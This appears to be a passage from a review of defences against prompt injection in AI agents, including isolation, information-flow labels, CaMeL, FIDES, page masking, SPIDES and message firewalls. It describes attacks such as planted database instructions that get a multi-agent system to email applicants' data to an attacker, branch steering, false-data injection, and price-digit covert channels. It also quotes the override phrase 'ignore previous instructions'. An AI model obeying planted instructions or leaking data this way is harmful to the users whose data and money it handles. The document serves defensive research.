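| User | Different people's agents and data | All the agents that work for one person |
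| Publisher | Agents from different companies | Every agent from the same company, including any that an attacker has altered |
| Agent | Agents with different jobs | One agent's old and new tasks |
| Task | Different jobs, even by the same agent | All the agents working on one job |

Separating users is the minimum, and the second product IBM tested did not do even that reliably. Separating publishers is similar to how browsers separate websites, and it suits a company whose agents are built to work together. But one attacker can publish under several names, and a stolen publisher account could expose every agent from that publisher.

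IsolateGPT separates apps, which protects a calendar app from an AI travel agent. But text that misled the travel agent in one job could remain in its memory during later ones. Tracekit Box separates jobs, so the agent starts each one without memory of the last. Chrome similarly draws up its lists of permitted sites for each session. Starting fresh removes the misleading text, but also anything useful the agent had learned.

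Some designs go further and divide a single task into parts. With Sandlock, a developer can let one stage of a job read private files without network access, then pass selected results to another stage that can go online but has no access to the rest of the files. Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO in which permissions expire as soon as each part of a task is complete.

Finer boundaries would probably burden the employee more through extra work than through waiting for sandboxes to start. The employee would have to sign in again, approve more transfers, and repeat information that an agent used to remember. If the employee uses five agents on four tasks in a day, a separate micro-VM for every combination would mean at most 20 micro-VMs. Starting them at 100 milliseconds each would take two seconds in total, plus the time to load their software.

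Nobody can yet say which boundary prevents the most harm for a given amount of inconvenience. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running agents, including five on isolation and six on access control, and found that none of those 11 compared the two approaches on a shared test. A company therefore can't use published success rates to decide whether to strengthen isolation or narrow permissions.

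For the employee's trip, it seems sensible to give the travel agent a new sandbox for each booking, because it reads pages written by strangers. The calendar agent has less contact with outsiders, so it can keep its memory between tasks. Each agent should have its own limited token rather than one for her entire work account.

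## How can agents share results without leaking data or passing on commands?

If a sandbox stops the travel agent from contacting the calendar agent, the travel agent can't leak the employee's meetings, but it also can't find out when she is free. If the sandbox lets them exchange ordinary text, client names can leak in one direction and a stranger's instructions can pass in the other. Screening each message for harmful content is unreliable because the same sentence can be harmless or harmful depending on who wrote it and who receives it.

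Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and ordinary software enforces where the labelled data may go, regardless of what the text means. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, but the versions for agents are mostly research prototypes.

### Two labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a secrecy label and a trust label. The secrecy label lists who may read the data. The trust label records whether an outsider could have written or changed it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

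readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

result is trusted only if both pieces are trusted

For example, if Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. A language model could use anything in its conversation, so whatever it writes gets the combined label of everything it has read.

Software then checks two rules before each action. The agent may do something consequential, such as making a payment, only if everything that could have influenced the decision is trusted. It may send data only to recipients on the list of readers.

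In the travel example, suppose the agent reads four things in turn. The calendar contains only entries the employee wrote herself, and the airline's reply quotes a fare meant only for her.

| What the agent reads | Label of the new text | Label of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| Her private calendar | Trusted, employee and employer | Trusted, employee and employer |
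| A public hotel review | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, employee and employer |
| The airline's reply | Untrusted, employee and airline | Untrusted, employee only |

The agent now tries to send the airline a message asking it to hold a seat on Thursday. The message breaks both rules, because the review might have influenced it and the airline isn't allowed to read anything that could have come from the calendar. The agent can't add the flight to her work calendar either, because her employer is no longer on the list of readers. The message may contain nothing secret, but the software can't determine that.

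Labels can only become stricter as the conversation goes on, so the order of the steps matters. If the agent had asked for the whole week's fares before it opened the calendar, both rules would have allowed the request. The origin rule from Trail of Bits has the same drawback in a cruder form. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. When they added labels and checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of Slack tasks it completed fell from 93 to 20 per cent.

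### What a safe exception requires

The employee can't book a flight unless the system makes two exceptions. It has to release her travel date to the airline and let an untrusted fare influence a purchase. Researchers call releasing secret data "declassification" and accepting untrusted data "endorsement".

A safe exception has to limit how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight days carries three, but free text has no fixed limit. Costa and colleagues therefore add the type of an answer to its label, so that a policy can allow a yes or no from a stranger's email but block a sentence from the same email. A yes or no is too short to contain a hidden command, but it may still be enough to trigger a payment.

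The limit also has to cover repeated attempts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies such a gap in CaMeL, a well-known defence. CaMeL tracks data inside the program it runs, but not in the loop that restarts the program after a failure. If a secret determines whether the program fails, an attacker who can keep triggering restarts could learn the secret one bit at a time.

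An attacker must not be able to choose what the system releases, or when. If the agent has read nothing untrusted when it decides to send the date, the decision comes from the employee's request. If it decides after reading the review, somebody else may have influenced the decision, so the system should ask her before sending the date.

Finally, a reviewer has to be able to find the exception afterwards. In Garby and colleagues' programming language for agents, a developer has to write an explicit command to endorse data as trusted. Their computer-checked proof shows that endorsing data doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, but it doesn't show whether the endorsement was wise.

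### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the division of work:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. It never sees the web pages, emails or other results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
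3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to the reader, a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the reader's answer with tags for its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags before each tool call.

If a hotel review contains an instruction to email the employee's passport, the model reading the review may be fooled. The email still isn't sent, because the program has no step that sends email and the model can't add one.

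Reports differ widely on how much the CaMeL defense reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

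Two things probably explain much of the difference. The first is whether the model reliably writes a program that the interpreter can run. *MetaPermit* (2026), which also tested CaMeL, found that the result depends on this, and many runs ended with a list of emails or transactions instead of an answer. The second is whether CaMeL's data policies are on. Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed, so results measured without them are for a weaker defence.

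The fixed program doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false data, so the agent can pay the wrong account even when every step is one the user wanted. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time against CaMeL's normal mode.

An attacker may also choose which of the planner's prewritten steps an agent follows. This matters most for agents that work by looking at a screen, because their plans need many alternatives. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a complete plan before it saw the screen, including what to do if, say, a cookie notice appeared. In an attack they call branch steering, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent followed its plan and clicked on it. The plan-first design kept up to 57 per cent of the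 performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting each branch to certain websites and tools, and asking the user for critical values that would otherwise have to come from an untrusted page. The cookie branch would then not be allowed to open an advertiser's site.

### Two secure agents can form an insecure pair

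CaMeL protects a single agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection can fail between connected agents. The researchers connected three CaMeL agents. One searched a database, another sent messages, and an orchestrator instructed both. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

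The attack succeeded even though each agent followed CaMeL's rules. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the planted text as data. The orchestrator then pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. The messaging agent's planner therefore read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

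Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can refer to by name but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the data. In the travel example, "Find her free days in this period" would be the instruction, and dates taken from a conference website would be data.

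Each of five models was tested against 949 attacks. On average, 12.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the split messages. The attacks that got past the separate CaMeLs all turned data into instructions in the same way.

On a second benchmark, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers left CaMeL's data policies off, so full protection would probably reduce completion further.

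This solution suits a company's agent network, where one agent acts as the user of another and the same company can run the interpreter for both. It is harder to apply to the airline's agent, because the employee's software can send the airline labelled data but can't make the airline respect the labels.

### FIDES tracks labels as the agent works

Planning every step in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time. It shows the planner any result that wouldn't make the conversation's label stricter and replaces the rest with named placeholders, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the contents.

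Suppose the employee asks the agent to check her email for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request, so it has a reader answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the details into another placeholder and passes that to the calendar, so it never sees the text of the email.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES's placeholders alone cut this to 21, and those attacks still worked because the planner could look inside the placeholders. No attacks succeeded with the checks on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each version completed.

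| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks. Many of those tasks use tools that the policy permits even after the agent has read untrusted text, so FIDES's placeholders only made the tasks harder. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68 per cent.

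The perfect security score came from tests in which the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company wouldn't know in advance where attacks will come from. The tests also left out the restriction to short, typed answers, so they don't show how safe that exception is.

FIDES deliberately ignores leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If the travel agent asks about wheelchair access only when the calendar shows a hospital appointment, the hotel learns something from the question even though no calendar text left the browser. Costa and colleagues say that blocking such leaks would practically forbid any public action after the agent has read a secret.

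Most of these systems refuse an unsafe action or ask about it. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes one that instead generates a replacement action under a policy. It completed 1,607 of 2,240 attacked tasks securely, and no attack succeeded. However, the undefended agent in the same tests completed only 9 of 120 ordinary tasks, so the tests seem a poor guide to how much the defence would reduce a normal agent's performance.

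### Hiding parts of a web page

A browser agent has to see a page to use it, but the buttons it needs appear alongside text from strangers. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, hide the untrusted parts before the agent sees the page. On a hotel's page, the agent sees the menus and the booking button, but each review appears as a numbered box. The agent can ask a separate reader about a review, and that reader may reply only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. WebMCP-Phalanx uses a similar separate reader for tool descriptions.

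The agent may ask at most five questions about each hidden element and offer at most ten options in a list. Five choices from ten options each carry about 17 bits (5 × log₂ 10), roughly as much as two typed characters. Numeric answers can carry more, depending on the range the agent allows.

On ten websites built by the researchers, masking left the completion rate about the same and raised the median cost by 5 to 84 per cent. For a test on GitLab, the researchers strengthened the original attacks, which no longer worked on recent models, until they succeeded 17 per cent of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4. A warning in the agent's instructions reduced this to 8 per cent, and masking stopped every attack.

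A reader can still give a wrong answer of the right type. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite someone to her "dotfiles" project. The agent can't see the project names, so it asks the reader about each one, "Is this called dotfiles?" If an attacker's project induces the reader to answer yes, the agent invites the person to that project. Masking also isn't designed to protect secrets, and it fails when a task needs free text, such as a contributor's name, unless the user approves the text first.

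### SPIDES and the need for labels from websites

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds secrecy to masking. The paper presents this as an alternative to restoring the same-origin policy for agents. Restoring that policy would block useful transfers between sites and miss leaks within one site.

Each part of a page has a trust label and a list of websites that may receive it. SPIDES hides any part that would make the conversation's label stricter. The agent can ask to see a hidden part, but the conversation then takes on that part's label. After the agent reads a hotel review, for instance, every click on the airline's site needs the employee's approval.

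Because the browser can't tell what a click will do, SPIDES treats every click on a site where the user may have an account as consequential. It has a looser rule for typing into a form without submitting it, which allows the release of private data if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent or if the website is on the data's list of readers.

The website's operator has to supply the labels. The employee's saved card number, the airline's price and a passenger's review may all come from the same origin, so the browser treats all three as text from the airline. Only the airline knows which parts its customers wrote and which contain private data. The user lists the operators she trusts to label their pages, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

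Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites that they had built and labelled, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To simulate the worst case, the test software made an agent carry out the attack whenever it read a planted instruction, whatever the model would have done. SPIDES stopped all the attacks. Masking let through 5 to 7 per cent of them, all of which used false data, and a defence based on the same-origin policy let through 53 to 73 per cent.

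| Model | No defence | SPIDES | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without it, partly because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from the model. The model's supplier blocked some runs in which the model could see them. Masking did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, probably because more of these tasks needed free text.

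SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42. It also asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. At 20 such tasks a day, the employee would get about 37 requests. The tests assumed that the user judges every request correctly, so the perfect score may not hold if she starts approving requests out of habit.

Some data can still leak even if the user makes no mistakes. The list of readers names websites, not people, so SPIDES can't distinguish a message to the user's manager from one to a stranger on the same chat service. Missing labels are also dangerous, because SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public. An airline that added a review section and forgot to label it would silently remove the protection.

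### Will websites supply the labels?

Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to accessibility information, which many sites already provide. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules for each of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They also had a language model infer the labels from a page's structure, after removing all the text so that nobody could plant instructions in it. The model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, 6 per cent on Booking.com and 8.5 per cent on GitLab. When the researchers left one element unlabelled, attacks on GitLab succeeded 6 per cent of the time instead of never.

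*Secure-CUA* (2026) relies on rules that its developers wrote by hand for each application. This avoids waiting for the operators, but somebody has to update the rules when a site changes.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, doubts that site operators will ever label their pages reliably. Sites have been slow to adopt older security measures, and they don't always know what their advertisers' scripts will add. Iqbal's system, INTACT, instead records which script created or changed each element as the page loads. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's own records wrongly attributed 58.7 per cent of third-party elements to the site itself. INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't affect what the agent does with a booking button.

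Attacks added to 1,091 real pages got past INTACT's planner 12.8 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent for an ordinary planner. Those that did could only trigger a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7 per cent of tasks. But it trusts anything the site itself delivers, which would include a hotel review stored on the hotel's own server. Recording who added an element and asking the operator to say who wrote it therefore solve different parts of the problem, and a browser could do both.

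### Fixed formats for messages between agents

The employee's agent can't block everything the airline's agent writes, because it needs the reply. But it can require the reply to use fixed fields instead of free text. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) places two filters around a personal assistant that talks to companies' agents.

The incoming filter works in three steps. A language model converts the company's message into fields such as price per night, room type and dates. Ordinary code then checks each field against the permitted values and deletes everything else. Finally, it replaces names with codes, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". An attacker may fool the model in the first step, but the code still rejects anything that doesn't match the permitted fields and values.

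The outgoing filter makes personal data less precise before the assistant receives it. A home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". The filter never reads messages from outside, so a company's agent can't manipulate it into revealing more.

The researchers tried 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to extract private data from 85 to 10 per cent, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant from 60 to 3 per cent. In the travel tests, the finished plans were mostly as good or better with the filters, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant text to read. Each filter adds one model call per turn.

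In a comparison on travel tasks, a filter that withheld irrelevant data by passing or blocking each item whole let 67 per cent of the privacy attacks succeed, against 5.5 per cent for the two filters. An airline needs to know roughly where a passenger is travelling from, so a filter that can only pass or block the address passes all of it.

A correctly filled-in form can still contain false information. A price field accepts 145 euros whether or not that is the real price, and removing the sales talk may remove clues that would have made the assistant suspicious. Most of the manipulation that got through consisted of real products that the user hadn't asked for, such as insurance extras, and a format check can't separate these upsells from useful suggestions.

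A company can also identify a person by combining several vague facts. For example, few families from one region travel with two children, a wheelchair and a nut allergy. The airline can learn something even from a bare list of free days if the employee is unavailable every Tuesday morning. Two dishonest agents could also agree to encode data in the last digits of a price, as they could in the hours of a shared calendar.

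Fixed formats suit bookings because most possible answers are known in advance. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect these formats to work less well for programming or open-ended research, where the useful part of a message is often free text.

### Guarantees or better models?

Supporters of these designs want ordinary software to enforce the limits, so that an agent stays within them even when an attacker has manipulated its model. The alternative is to train models to ignore planted instructions and add detectors for the attacks that training doesn't stop. That approach needs no labels or new formats, works on any website and does not restrict what the agent can read.

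The best evidence that better models resist attacks comes from tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and completed 87 per cent of ordinary tasks. The attacks succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36 per cent against the older GPT-4.1. On these figures alone, it is reasonable to question whether CaMeL is worth its drawbacks.

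But 949 failed attacks don't prove that an attack can't work. Even for attacks of the same kind, the result is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.4 per cent, and an attacker can try thousands of times. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which attackers who adapted to their targets broke every leading model they tried. Detectors have the same weakness as the scanners that marketplaces use on skills. Iqbal quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

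The evidence for guarantees is strong but narrower than the zeros suggest. Costa and colleagues, Garby and colleagues, and Peters-Gill and colleagues argue formally that an attacker can't cross certain boundaries, however persuasive the text. Those arguments assume that the labels and software are correct, and both assumptions have failed. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could leak a secret when a program skipped a step. Suppose a program starts with the public note "this customer is rich" and deletes it only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never touches the note, so it keeps its public label and the program may email it to anyone.

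Tests in which the attacker controls the model's output, like those for SPIDES, also can't show which approach is safer in practice. They measure what happens after an attack on the model succeeds, so they don't measure how often one would succeed against GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

Guarantees and well-trained models each cover some of the other's gaps. A guarantee doesn't detect a fare that is too good to be true, but a sensible model might. Better models also work better within the guarantees, since the strongest models' performance dropped the least when they had to work through CaMeL. A well-trained model may be enough protection for comparing hotels, because a bad recommendation does little harm and the employee can check it. Paying for the flight or opening her confidential calendar requires limits that the model can't change.
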